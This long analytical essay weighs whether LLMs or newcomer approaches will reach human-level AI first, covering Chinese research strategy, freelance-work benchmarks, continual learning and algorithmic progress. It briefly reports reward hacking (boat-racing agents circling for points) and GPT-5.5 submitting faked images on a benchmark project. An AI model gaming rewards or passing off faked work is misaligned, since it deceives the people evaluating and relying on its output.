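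The program never needs an example from a person, so human skill doesn't limit how good it can get. Human skill might limit an LLM that imitates text, and practice on checkable tasks only partly solves that problem. Silver proposes an agent that acts over long periods and learns from what happens, with rewards based on measurable results in the world. It might discover methods that no person has thought of. What it learned about chess wouldn't necessarily help it with protein folding, but the same way of learning could work for both.

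Games make learning by trial and error look easier than it is. A Go program has exact rules, an undisputed winner and no penalty for losing a million games. Most work lacks all three advantages. A company that lets an untrained agent run its accounts for a year gets only one result to learn from, at great expense, and may not be able to tell which of the agent's decisions caused the loss. The rewards can also fail to match the intended goal. In an early OpenAI experiment, agents in a boat-racing game drove in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race.

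Ineffable therefore needs realistic simulations, or a great deal of real experience, and enough computing power to learn from it all. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips just to generate AlphaZero's practice games, so this is not a natural route for a tiny team. Google has the most experience with it, and Hassabis says Google is returning to it. The large labs already believe that reinforcement learning matters, so Silver's chances depend more on whether starting without human text is better than starting with it. If a head start from text does no harm, the large labs can add Silver's methods to the models they have, but if it traps a system in human ways of thinking, those models, their best asset, will hold them back.

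### China's other routes

A forecast of which country will reach human-level AI first can differ from a forecast of which company will. If LLMs get there first, the winner will probably be American. A new route could change that even without a Chinese breakthrough, since AMI is based in Paris and Ineffable in London, but most of the discussion is about China.

*Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) argues that American companies have bet too heavily on one approach while China supports several. Three of the four authors work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. The paper draws on statements by leading Chinese scientists, government plans and a review of 63 research papers by mainly Chinese authors.

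Some of the scientists reject LLMs outright. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, compares China's progress on LLMs to climbing Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. He wants an AI that sets its own tasks and has built-in values to guide what it explores. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences says only a system that mirrors the brain's structure will succeed. He is building on spiking neural networks, whose units send brief timed pulses as brain cells do.

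Others want to add to LLMs rather than replace them. Tang Jie, who founded Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models, thinks scaling "still has a long way to go" but doubts that it will be enough by itself. He would also like models to learn through a body in the physical world. Huang Tiejun, who founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, expects AGI to combine large models, brain-inspired methods and embodied AI, which learns by sensing and acting. These opinions give less reason than the study implies to think a newcomer could overtake the American labs.

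The review of papers is weaker evidence than the statements. Hannas and colleagues list 24 of the 63 papers as Chinese research on the problems that stop LLMs from reaching AGI. Several of these are ordinary LLM research of the kind done everywhere, including surveys of hallucination and of learning from examples in a prompt, and a study of more efficient ways to fine-tune a model. Their study also predates nearly two years of rapid progress, and its claim that LLMs have no real means of reasoning looks much less plausible now.

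In May 2023 Beijing's city government published a plan with five items on AGI technology, four of which concerned large models. The fifth called for "exploring new paths", including embodied and brain-inspired AI. In April 2024 the city's Haidian district, home to more than 90 developers of large models, issued a three-year plan for embodied AI. The state therefore supports other routes, but these plans suggest it treats them as a supplement to LLMs. The study doesn't show how the money is divided between them, which forecasters would most like to know.

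Hannas and colleagues conclude that the difference in approach may give China an advantage, and compare it with solar power, where early state support helped China reach at least 75% of world panel production. The comparison is only partly convincing, because solar panels already worked when China made them better and cheaper by producing them in enormous numbers. No one has yet made a non-LLM route to AGI work. A state that is good at expanding production might be very good at scaling up such a route but no better than anyone else at finding one that works.

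China could have an edge in embodied AI, though. A shorter CSET commentary reports that several leading Chinese scientists consider this the approach most likely to produce an early form of AGI, and that China has begun trying it across a whole city. According to Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), the United States leads in large models and software, and China leads in physical AI. Machines working in factories and streets could supply the kind of data that American startups now buy from people who wear cameras on their foreheads. If AGI needs that data more than it needs text, China's odds of reaching it first should be better than its LLM rankings suggest.

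### RAND's case for hedging

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, reached a similar policy conclusion in *Charting Multiple Courses to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). According to AEI's *A World with Smart AI but Not Human-Level AI* (2025), RAND's researchers doubt that making language models ever larger will lead to AGI. They argue that these models present wrong answers as if they were certain and rely on memorised patterns, so they can fail when someone rewords a simple problem. They also expect good training text to run short and energy to become too expensive. They recommend that the United States, in its competition with China, support a range of approaches, including brain-inspired computing and neural networks with physical laws built in.

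Some of those criticisms look dated after 2026, but the case for a portfolio requires only a reasonable chance that LLMs will fail and a cheaper alternative that few people are funding. The earlier illustrative timing example, in which LLMs have a 70% chance of being able to reach AGI, shows why. The table shows how much the chance that *someone* reaches AGI rises if a government doubles the speed of one of the two routes.

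| | Within 2 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Double the speed of LLM research | +16 points | +2 points |
| Double the speed of the new route | +6 points | +8 points |

Extra work on LLMs helps far more over two years, but extra work on the new route matters more over ten, because only the new route can help if LLMs cannot reach AGI. Doubling the effort on the new route should also cost much less than doubling the effort on LLMs. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* notes that American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. A government would therefore have to spend an enormous amount to make a noticeable difference to LLMs.

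A government can fund brain-inspired AI while expecting LLMs to reach human-level AI first, so China's support for several routes isn't evidence that its leaders have given up on LLMs. The country that funds an alternative also doesn't necessarily gain an advantage from it. If Chinese or American researchers publish a cheap new method, people in both countries can use it, including those at the large labs.

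## Evidence on whether large language models can reach human level

The newcomers' chances depend mostly on how likely LLMs are to reach human level first. In early 2025, most researchers who answered a widely quoted survey doubted that more scaling would be enough. Some of their reasons look outdated after the results of 2026, but others still hold.

### What researchers thought in 2025

A March 2025 report on the future of AI from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, included a survey in which 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The survey had 475 participants (AAAI, 2025). About 67% of them worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students.

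The 76% measures doubt about "scaling up" "current AI approaches", though people often quote it as a verdict on LLMs. "Current AI approaches" covers every method in use at the time, including LLMs, and "scaling up" leaves out new ideas. Someone who expected the first AGI to be an LLM with a better memory and a new training method could honestly have answered "unlikely". LeCun's best-known statement on the subject is also limited to scaling. Transformer reports that before he left Meta, he ruled out reaching human-level AI by scaling LLMs alone.

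The number of people behind the 76% may also be well below 475, because respondents chose which themes to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI. If the AGI questions drew a similar share, the figure comes from roughly 150 to 260 people. They may also have favored older methods more than researchers at the large labs do. Of those who answered on reasoning, 61.8% thought human-level reasoning would need symbolic techniques for at least half of the job.

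The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists the weaknesses the AAAI panel saw in existing systems, including long-term planning, causal reasoning, continual learning and episodic memory (memory of particular events). The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when models trained to reason through practice on checkable tasks were still new. Respondents could not have known how much that training would achieve, so the survey is weak evidence about planning and reasoning today. Much less has changed in memory and continual learning.

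### Freelance work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures whether AI agents can do freelance jobs to a professional standard. It contains 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as animation, architecture, product design and data analysis. Each project includes a brief, the files needed to do the work, and a professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

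For each project, an agent gets the brief and the files. Three human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

| Date | Best agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Between October 2025 and July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
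| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The two middle figures come from 新智元, and the last from Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.2. Anthropic gave about 21% for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Better models explain only part of the rise. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* announced the July results, and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes the test setup. Each agent had a virtual computer with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent played a demanding client and sent work back for revision. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, against $50 for the other models, because it costs more to run. But GPT-5.5 reached only 6.3% in the same round, so the model clearly matters a great deal. The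 tools and the second agent don't change what the model learns from, so all of this progress came from today's technical route.

The failures of 2025 also suggest that much of the problem was ordinary unreliability. Mazeika and colleagues judged 45.6% of the agents' deliverables to be of poor quality, but they also found 35.7% incomplete and 17.6% with corrupted files. Some agents delivered eight seconds of video when the client asked for eight minutes. A system that checks its work can catch mistakes like these without a new theory of learning.

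A score of 41.3% doesn't mean that Fable 5.2 is 41.3% of the way to human level. The index compares the agent with a different specialist on every project, which is a harder test than AGI requires, since hardly any single person could match an animator, an architect and a sound engineer. But the projects are self-contained, which makes the test much easier in another way. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves talking to the client or being part of a team, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a site's search ranking. They note that an AI scoring 100% might still do worse than people at the excluded work.

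Models did worse on a test of more ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, the research institute where she works. None met the institute's standard for an employee, including the two in the title, which lead its general index of AI capabilities. The models may do so much better on freelance work than on this test because a freelance brief contains most of what the worker needs to know, whereas an employee relies on things picked up over months in the same office.

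### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge and Claude settled a question about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had worked on since 1859. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Mowshowitz reported. The first version of the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and a later version has 76,000.

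Memorisation cannot explain the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, since there was no answer to memorise. The proof is also evidence against the view that LLMs lose track of long chains of reasoning. Yuan Cao, whose startup combines LLMs with symbolic methods, had compared an LLM to a net that always has some small holes, however densely it is woven. The proof suggests that these holes may matter less than he thinks.

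Alpöge's guidance leaves some doubt about how much of the achievement was Claude's. OpenAI's results from October are less open to this doubt, because an unreleased model was given about 4,000 mathematics problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It solved or made progress on 372 of them, or about 9%, which would be a remarkably high rate for a mathematician working on open problems.

Mathematics is still unusually well suited to today's training, because attempts are easy to check and failed ones use up only computing time. Someone else also chose the problem for the Claude model that found the proof. The model will not have any new mathematics from the proof available later unless Anthropic trains it on the proof or includes the proof in its input, whereas a human mathematician who spent months on such a proof would become better at mathematics.

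### Learning on the job

Claude lacks continual learning. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that a person who explains something to a language model in one conversation has to explain it again in the next, unless the software around the model has saved notes. *Continual Learning* discusses a 2025 definition of AGI that divides human intelligence into the abilities psychologists measure. It puts progress on long-term memory storage at effectively zero.

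People can learn from a few examples and retain what they learn, but these are separate abilities. A system that updated its parameters every night could still need a million examples of each new thing. An LLM can pick up a pattern from two or three examples in a prompt, but it loses the pattern when the conversation ends.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, thinks the lack of these abilities is the main reason to doubt that AGI is close. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he describes a dinner with a biologist who spends part of her time deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher at the table replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that developers could easily train a model to do this. Patel thinks the researcher missed the point, because the answer depends on how her laboratory prepares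 its slides and her week is full of similar small judgements. He argues that building a training pipeline for each one would take more work than it saved, whereas a new colleague would learn them by being told.

Patel also points to the industry that sells AI labs practice environments, where models learn to use a web browser or make a financial model in Excel. He argues that this spending is wasted if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't.

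The second half of that argument is better than the first. A lab that expected continual learning in two years would still buy Excel practice today if it earned back the cost within one. The spending is evidence that labs expect to need this practice this year, but it is little evidence of what they expect for 2028. Patel grants that it makes sense to teach a model common tools once instead of separately for every customer, but he replies that most jobs depend on skills specific to one company. Epoch's test supports him on this point.

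The rise in the Remote Labor Index doesn't refute Patel either. The test projects are private, but a lab can buy training tasks in 3D modelling or video editing without seeing them. A model trained that way would score well and still be unable to pick up the next skill without help. But Patel also wrote that models were becoming more useful only at the pace people with long timelines expected, and a jump from 2.5% to 41.3% on paid work in thirteen months is hard to reconcile with that claim.

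A commenter on Patel's essay offers three ways around the problem. The first is that LLMs could speed up research on continual learning without being good at it themselves. If continual learning is 5 to 15 years away at the normal pace, research running five times as fast would need one to three years. Patel finds it "super implausible" that an AI without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century. But an assistant that writes the code and analyses the experiments could shorten the search without having the key insight. At the doubled pace METR estimated for Anthropic, 5 to 15 years would become 2.5 to 7.5 years, if the doubling applies to this kind of research.

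Second, the commenter suggests that practice in enough different environments might teach a model to cope with unfamiliar ones by taking notes. Third, the commenter suggests that a company could learn even if its individual agents couldn't. Suppose a model needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person to learn a trade, but 10,000 copies are doing the work. If the developer collects what they learn and trains the next version on it, the model gets the experience it needs in a tenth of the time a person takes. This works for consultancy or bookkeeping but, as the commenter concedes, not for winning a war, because nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars.

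### Byrnes's argument about frozen networks

Steven Byrnes, who expects a brain-like algorithm to replace LLMs, has a more technical reason to think that they can't learn this way. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he points out that a person who learns a subject changes the connections in their brain over weeks or months. An LLM trained to imitate that person has frozen parameters, so it would have to use only its temporary internal activity to reproduce what the brain achieves through millions of small lasting changes.

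He illustrates the problem with a thought experiment:

1. Train an LLM on text from which someone has removed all linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, and everything that depends on it.
2. Put several linear algebra textbooks into its context window.
3. Ask it hard questions that the textbooks don't answer directly.

Byrnes predicts that an LLM with frozen parameters would fail to learn an unfamiliar subject from a textbook. An LLM produces each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can build only on the ones before it. To understand eigenvectors, the model must first understand matrix multiplication, and before that, matrices. If the subject has more such steps than one pass allows, the model can't understand the textbook. Byrnes argues that writing notes doesn't help, because the model reads them with the same parameters and the same number of layers,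 so the same limit applies. A human student, by contrast, changes as she studies, and after a month she can easily read sentences that once meant nothing to her.

Nobody has run the experiment, so Byrnes supports his prediction with what he sees in existing models. Labs spend billions of dollars a year on training data, which fits his view that LLMs use familiar concepts well and new ones badly. He also cites researchers who find that LLMs fall back on familiar ideas when the work is really new, and he notes that LLMs struggle with large private codebases unlike anything on the internet.

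The most persistent critic in the discussion replies that the limit on steps applies to one token, not to a whole chain of reasoning. When a model writes a word, the result of its last layer becomes available to its first layer at the next step. A model could use this to write out an explanation of a matrix in whatever form it can process most easily, try another if that one fails, and build on whichever works. Reinforcement learning could reward it for writing useful notes. The critic admits that this might be messy and very inefficient, but says the same of how people invented linear algebra. Another participant agrees with Byrnes and expects that trying to squeeze months of learning into about ten steps would fail in practice.

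The dispute is about how many new, interlocking ideas a model can hold in its notes before it can no longer interpret them. It can clearly handle some, since Nvidia's added memory helped Claude Opus 5 master the unfamiliar public games of ARC-AGI-3, though each game has only a few rules to discover. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis involves far more interlocking ideas, and Claude must have relied on intermediate results that no training text contained. Byrnes could answer that those results were made from concepts mathematicians already had. For his argument, the theorem itself matters less than whether the proof contains a concept new to mathematics that Claude invented and then built on.

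The number of steps can also change. One participant asked what would happen if a model's first layer could receive the last layer's output for the previous token directly, instead of only the written word. GPT-6 Astra's "recurrent depth" design seems to go in that direction by moving some reasoning into hidden internal states. If a model can do more serial work before it writes anything, the gibberish problem should at least start later.

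Even if Byrnes is right about frozen networks, developers can resume training them. He says he isn't ruling out a system in which ordinary software collects an LLM's experience and repeatedly retrains the LLM on it. The learning would then come from the retraining, not from imitation. In February 2026 the Japanese company Sakana published a faster way to do something similar, called Doc-to-LoRA. A LoRA is a small set of extra parameters that adjusts a model without altering the rest. Producing one normally takes thousands of training steps, but Sakana trained a second network to predict those parameters immediately from a document. The LLM can then use the document's contents without having the document in its context window.

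Byrnes called this a cool idea but not "real" continual learning, and his objection is reasonable. Storing the contents of a manual is much easier than becoming a better engineer over a year, which requires noticing what went wrong and working out why. The July tests on the Remote Labor Index showed how hard that can be. 新智元 reports that when AI judges replaced the human evaluators, they overrated GPT-5.5's work almost threefold. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 had submitted faked images, which an evaluator could discover only by opening the 3D model. An agent that misjudged its own work that badly would learn the wrong lessons from it, whether or not its parameters were updated.

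### Do text predictors build a model of the world?

LeCun objects to LLMs for a different reason. He thinks text alone can't give a system a proper understanding of how the world works. Transformer describes two studies that tested a simplified version of this claim, with conflicting results.

The first is the Othello study, in which a small GPT trained only on lists of moves developed an internal representation of the board. The researchers found it by training a separate small network to predict the position of the pieces from the GPT's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the GPT's predictions changed to moves legal in the new position. The GPT was therefore using its internal representation of the board to choose moves.

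In a study of driving directions in New York, a model gave nearly perfect directions, but when the researchers reconstructed the map that those directions implied, they found impossible streets. The flaws made little difference on normal trips, but the directions became much worse once the researchers added detours.

Othello may be the easier case. It has 64 squares and a few strict rules, so a network that gets the rules slightly wrong will keep predicting illegal moves, and training will correct it. A city has thousands of junctions, and a network can do well by combining remembered routes as long as the test resembles the training data. Good performance is therefore weak evidence of a sound internal model unless the test includes something unexpected.

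Neither study establishes what a frontier model represents internally. Both networks were tiny by comparison and learned from a single kind of sequence, while a frontier model learns from many descriptions of the same streets, along with images and practice. The New York result is a good reason to expect odd failures in unusual situations, but not to conclude that LLMs can never build an accurate map, since the Othello network built one.

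### What would change the odds

Another famous proof by an LLM would add fairly little evidence, because LLMs already showed in 2026 that they can produce them. An LLM agent that spent six months in one organisation and improved as fast as a new employee, without its developer training it on that job, would be much stronger evidence that LLMs are enough to reach human level. Most benchmarks can't detect this kind of learning. Parth Asawa, a PhD student at UC Berkeley, complains that the field measures how smart agents are and not how much they learn, and he is designing benchmarks that measure learning directly. If agents' scores on such benchmarks stayed flat while their scores on ordinary ones kept rising, the sceptics would have a much stronger case.

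A lab could also run a smaller version of Byrnes's experiment by removing one branch of mathematics from a mid-sized model's training text. If the model succeeded, that would refute the core of his argument, while a failure would be weaker evidence in its favor because a larger model might succeed.

Patel's argument suggests two more things to watch. If a lab stopped buying practice tasks for particular occupations because its models could learn new software by themselves, that would be a strong sign that AGI was near. The Remote Labor Index could also add kinds of work that no lab has trained for. If the leading models scored about 40% there too, their skill would be general, while a score of about 3% would mean that most of the past year's rise came from practice on each type of job.

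How much the results of 2026 should already have changed a forecast depends on how much more likely those results were if LLMs will reach human level first than if they won't. The doubtful forecaster in the first worked example gave LLMs a 40% chance of getting there first. If the results were three times as likely in the case where LLMs win, that chance rises to 67%, and the newcomers' chance falls from 32.5% to 20% when the other two routes are scaled down in proportion. If the results were only one and a half times as likely, LLMs rise to 50% and the newcomers fall to 28%. A forecaster who gives most weight to the mathematics will be closer to the threefold estimate, while one who gives most weight to Epoch's office tasks will be closer to the lower one.

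Doubts about continual learning in particular should raise newcomers' chances less than these sums imply. Patel expects it to arrive in stages, as the ability to learn from examples in a prompt did. He expects one lab to release a partial version, its rivals to work out how it was done by using it, and all of them to improve on it over the following 5 to 10 years, without the first lab gaining a runaway lead. On his view, LLMs lack something important, but the companies that now build them are still the most likely to add it.

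## Evidence on whether a small team could make the decisive advance

If LLMs fall short, the newcomers' chances depend on how much computing power a team needs to find the missing idea, and how much more it needs to turn that idea into AGI. AI researchers have argued about this since before LLMs existed, usually while debating how suddenly AI would improve.

### One big insight or many small ones

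In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the question on the blog Overcoming Bias, and they held a live rematch in 2011 (Dai and Crowley, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*). As Scott Alexander summarises their positions in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected many people to invent and improve many technologies over decades, each building on the last, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways. Yudkowsky thought that once researchers had human-like AI, extra computing power and the AI's own research would take it far beyond people within a few hours to a few years. He has since described the key to such a jump as a "secret sauce".

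If AGI takes thousands of small insights, no team can come up with more than a small share of them, so the winner will probably be a big organisation that is good at collecting other people's ideas. If it takes one or two large insights, a single team could alone have the decisive insight.

The team that makes the decisive advance need not be small. Yudkowsky's examples of sudden advances include the Wright brothers' aeroplane and Bitcoin, but also nuclear weapons, which took a vast wartime programme, and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. When he pictured how an AI project might take off, he imagined an exciting result followed by "a boardroom decision to go all in and invest $100M", which is well beyond the budget of a few people working in a basement.

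Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took over the case for gradual progress in a 2018 essay, and Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated it at length in an online chat. Christiano's argument is mostly economic. If a developer can raise some sum to train an AGI that could take over the world, he argues, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half as much for an AGI that would merely transform the world, and to collect six months of enormous profits. On this view, a profitable breakthrough wouldn't go unexploited until a small team found it. Cruder versions would come first and attract rich competitors, one of which would probably win.

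Yudkowsky replied that a forerunner can contain nearly all the ideas behind a breakthrough and have almost none of its effect. For example, no cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas was handling 10% as many transactions a year earlier. He also expected AGI to appear first as a research prototype, far ahead of anything on sale, so profits from earlier products would give rivals little warning.

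Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. Yudkowsky saw a sharp break in the trend. Christiano guessed that progress would look smooth if plotted against research spending, because computer Go had gone from lone programmers to a large DeepMind team. He thinks big jumps are easier where nobody has spent much, and he expected AI to attract so much money that few such openings would remain. If he is right about AlphaGo, the advance came from a well-funded lab entering a field that had received little money, which isn't encouraging for small teams.

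In 2021 Christiano put spending on AI research at around $10 billion a year and was betting that it would reach trillions. LLMs have since attracted money on roughly that scale, but other routes have not. World models and reinforcement learning are hardly neglected, since the four startups described earlier have raised over $6 billion between them, but there could still be a brain-like algorithm that nobody is funding.

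Alexander compares an overlooked breakthrough to a company that keeps improving its products but forgets to set up a sales department. The comparison makes Christiano's case look stronger than it is, because every company knows what a sales department is, while a lab that wants a better learning algorithm doesn't know which of many obscure proposals to fund.

### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers have since replaced some of these analogies with measurements. To estimate algorithmic progress, they choose a level of performance and calculate how much computing power a model needs to reach it. If a model from 2020 needed 10^21 operations to predict text with a certain accuracy and one from 2022 needed a quarter as many, algorithms improved fourfold in two years.

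*Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, analyzes more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and finds that the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 90% confidence interval of 2 to 22 months. At that pace, matching the performance of a $100 million training run would cost about $550,000 five years later, even without cheaper chips, which some small teams could afford.

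Anson Ho, who led that study, explains in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* why the estimate is uncertain. His method assumed that every lab had equally good algorithms at any time, which is false, and one critic thinks the true rate could be as much as nine times slower. Ho's best guess is now faster, about tenfold a year when all stages of training are included, but his 80% interval runs from twofold to fiftyfold.

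Some of the highest estimates of algorithmic progress measure the fall in computing power needed to match existing models. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that this requirement fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. One way to catch up with little computing power is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's output. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's abilities for 3% of the original computing power. Distillation helps followers a great deal, but it requires a better model to copy, so it can't by itself put a newcomer ahead.

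### Where the gains came from

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions were responsible for algorithmic progress. They trained small transformers, changed one component at a time, and measured how much computing power each version needed to reach the same accuracy. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Compared with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the kind of network that transformers replaced, all the changes together, including the switch to the transformer, reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7.

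Even after they added published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, the total came to less than 100-fold. Ho and colleagues had estimated 22,000-fold.

To explain the gap, they trained LSTMs and transformers in a range of sizes, from 1.6 million parameters to between 20 and 30 million. The transformer's advantage grew as the models did. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The benefit of one other improvement, the 2022 move from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling, also grew with scale. Developers had been making their networks too big for the amount of text they trained on, and the move corrected the balance. The table shows how large these gains would be if the trends continued up to the size of a typical notable model in 2023.

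| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352-fold |
| Better balance between network size and text | 3.7-fold |
| Improvements that don't depend on scale | 2.6-fold |
| All together | about 3,360-fold |

For a developer training with only 10^16 operations, the same decade of algorithmic research may have brought just a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would give. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has benefited developers with the most computing power far more than small ones.

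A single change of architecture accounts for 72% of the gain, measured in multiplications, which looks like Yudkowsky's secret sauce. But developers got most of that gain gradually, as they spent more on computing power, which is closer to what Hanson and Christiano had in mind.

The 352-fold figure is extrapolated from LSTM experiments that used less than 10^17 operations to a scale of about 10^22, so a small error in the slope would change it a lot. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large transformers but not large LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. Ho mostly accepts the argument about scale but thinks better training data is also responsible for much of the progress. That wouldn't help small teams, since the best data is expensive.

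On the other hand, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* suggests that the dependence on scale is even stronger. Gundlach and colleagues treated mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, as a fixed twofold gain, but two other groups have estimated gains of 7-fold and 20-fold that grow with computing power.

### What it costs to find an idea

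An idea that helps mainly at large scale may still take little computing power to find. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models of their time, and adds up the computing power used in the published experiments behind each one. Researchers could have developed about half of them with eight H100 chips. About half also needed no more operations than training GPT-2 did.

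The transformer was one of the advances that needed little computation. Its inventors used about 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight chips. At the price quoted earlier for Byrnes's scenario, $200,000 for 3 × 10^23 operations, this computation would cost about $27 today. The transformer also beat the LSTM in the smallest experiments that Gundlach and colleagues ran, so its inventors didn't need a data centre to see that it was good. A university group could have done the same work, although the inventors were at Google.

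Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, later tests at large scale and anything that labs kept secret. They also give every innovation equal weight, though most of those Gundlach and colleagues tested improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. The number of operations used to develop an innovation has grown about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that took almost no computation. If that continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 operations, or about $670,000 at the same price, and around 1,000 H100s. A startup could easily afford that, but most university groups couldn't. However, these innovations are refinements to a mature route, and the first steps on a new one might take much less computation.

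### When the advantage appears only at scale

Some good ideas show little benefit in small experiments. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a transformer needs. Researchers tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, which had memory to spare, so its benefits weren't obvious. It later became crucial for large models.

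A new method could even start out worse than the old one. In this invented example, the two are equally efficient at 10^24 operations, and the new method's relative efficiency doubles with every tenfold increase in computing power. The transformer's efficiency relative to the LSTM grew somewhat faster than that. Costs are calculated using the same price as before.

| Operations used by the old method | Cost | What the new method needs for the same result |
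|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | $670 | 8 times as much |
| 10^22 | $6,700 | 4 times as much |
| 10^23 | $67,000 | Twice as much |
| 10^24 | $670,000 | The same |
| 10^25 | $6.7 million | Half as much |
| 10^27 | $670 million | An eighth as much |

A university group with $50,000 can afford to compare the methods at the scales in the top two rows, where its new method does worse both times. A careful group will notice that the gap has halved and work out that the new method should do better at larger scales. But if better tuning would have cut the gap in the first row from 8 to 6, the same calculation would give a 1.9-fold advantage at 10^27 operations instead of an 8-fold one, so two small experiments can't show whether the advantage would be large or modest.

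To prove its case, the group needs a run in the bottom part of the table, and even at 10^25 operations, a run with the new method costs about $3.3 million. Until then, the group can show funders only a trend line and a method that has lost every comparison so far.

Using the method to overtake the leaders costs far more. Matching what a large lab gets from a $670 million run with the old method would take about $83 million, an eighth as much. A startup with $1 billion could afford that, but the university group could not. If the lab then copied the method and spent its usual $670 million, it would get a model that would take about 20 times as much computing power to train with the old method. So a rich newcomer could profit from such a discovery, but only until the lab copied it.

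A large lab might also find the method first. Forethought points out that more computing power makes such ideas easier to recognise. If nobody had invented the transformer until 2026, even a badly built one might have beaten the LSTM 100-fold, and researchers would have needed little insight to notice. Josephson reports Tom Davidson's objection that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though fewer projects now train at the largest scale. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading lab now means dozens or hundreds of H100s. Both points seem right, and together they favour organisations that can afford medium-sized experiments, including well-funded startups.

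### Byrnes's reply

All these measurements come from language models, but Steven Byrnes expects the decisive algorithm to be something else. He thinks the history of LLMs slightly favours his view. He describes two schools of thought in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). One holds that people working on a machine-learning problem soon get close to the best efficiency that their data and hardware allow. The other expects a huge number of further improvements that take thousands of person-years to find.

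Byrnes belongs to the first school, and Christiano agrees with it on this point. In 2018 Christiano thought it plausible that 20 good graduate students from 1990 could nearly match the best AI of 2017 in three years, or 60 person-years of work, if they had a big budget and modern data, hardware and non-AI software. He expects many rich competitors to enter the field before AGI arrives, but his estimate suggests that a small team can do a lot once the right tools exist.

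Byrnes estimates that, excluding the transformer itself, researchers have made the core learning algorithm of LLMs less than ten times more efficient since 2018. As a check, he compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, a small model that matches it and costs $73 to train. He roughly divides that 600-fold fall into 8-fold from better data, 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from the learning algorithm and 2.5-fold from making better use of the chips. If a new kind of AI also had only modest improvements left to find once it worked, a small team might make them before anyone else joined in.

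He doesn't consider such analogies strong evidence for either school. He adds that the comparison understates his case, because brain-like AI wouldn't depend on data and computing power the way LLMs do, and because researchers could test ideas much faster.

Data probably does give large labs a big advantage today. A commenter on the post notes that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two public models from 2023 on a common-sense test with about a tenth of the computing power. Byrnes suspects the reason was its training data, which included about 20 times as much text from books. But an AI that learned from its own experience wouldn't need Google's collection of books.

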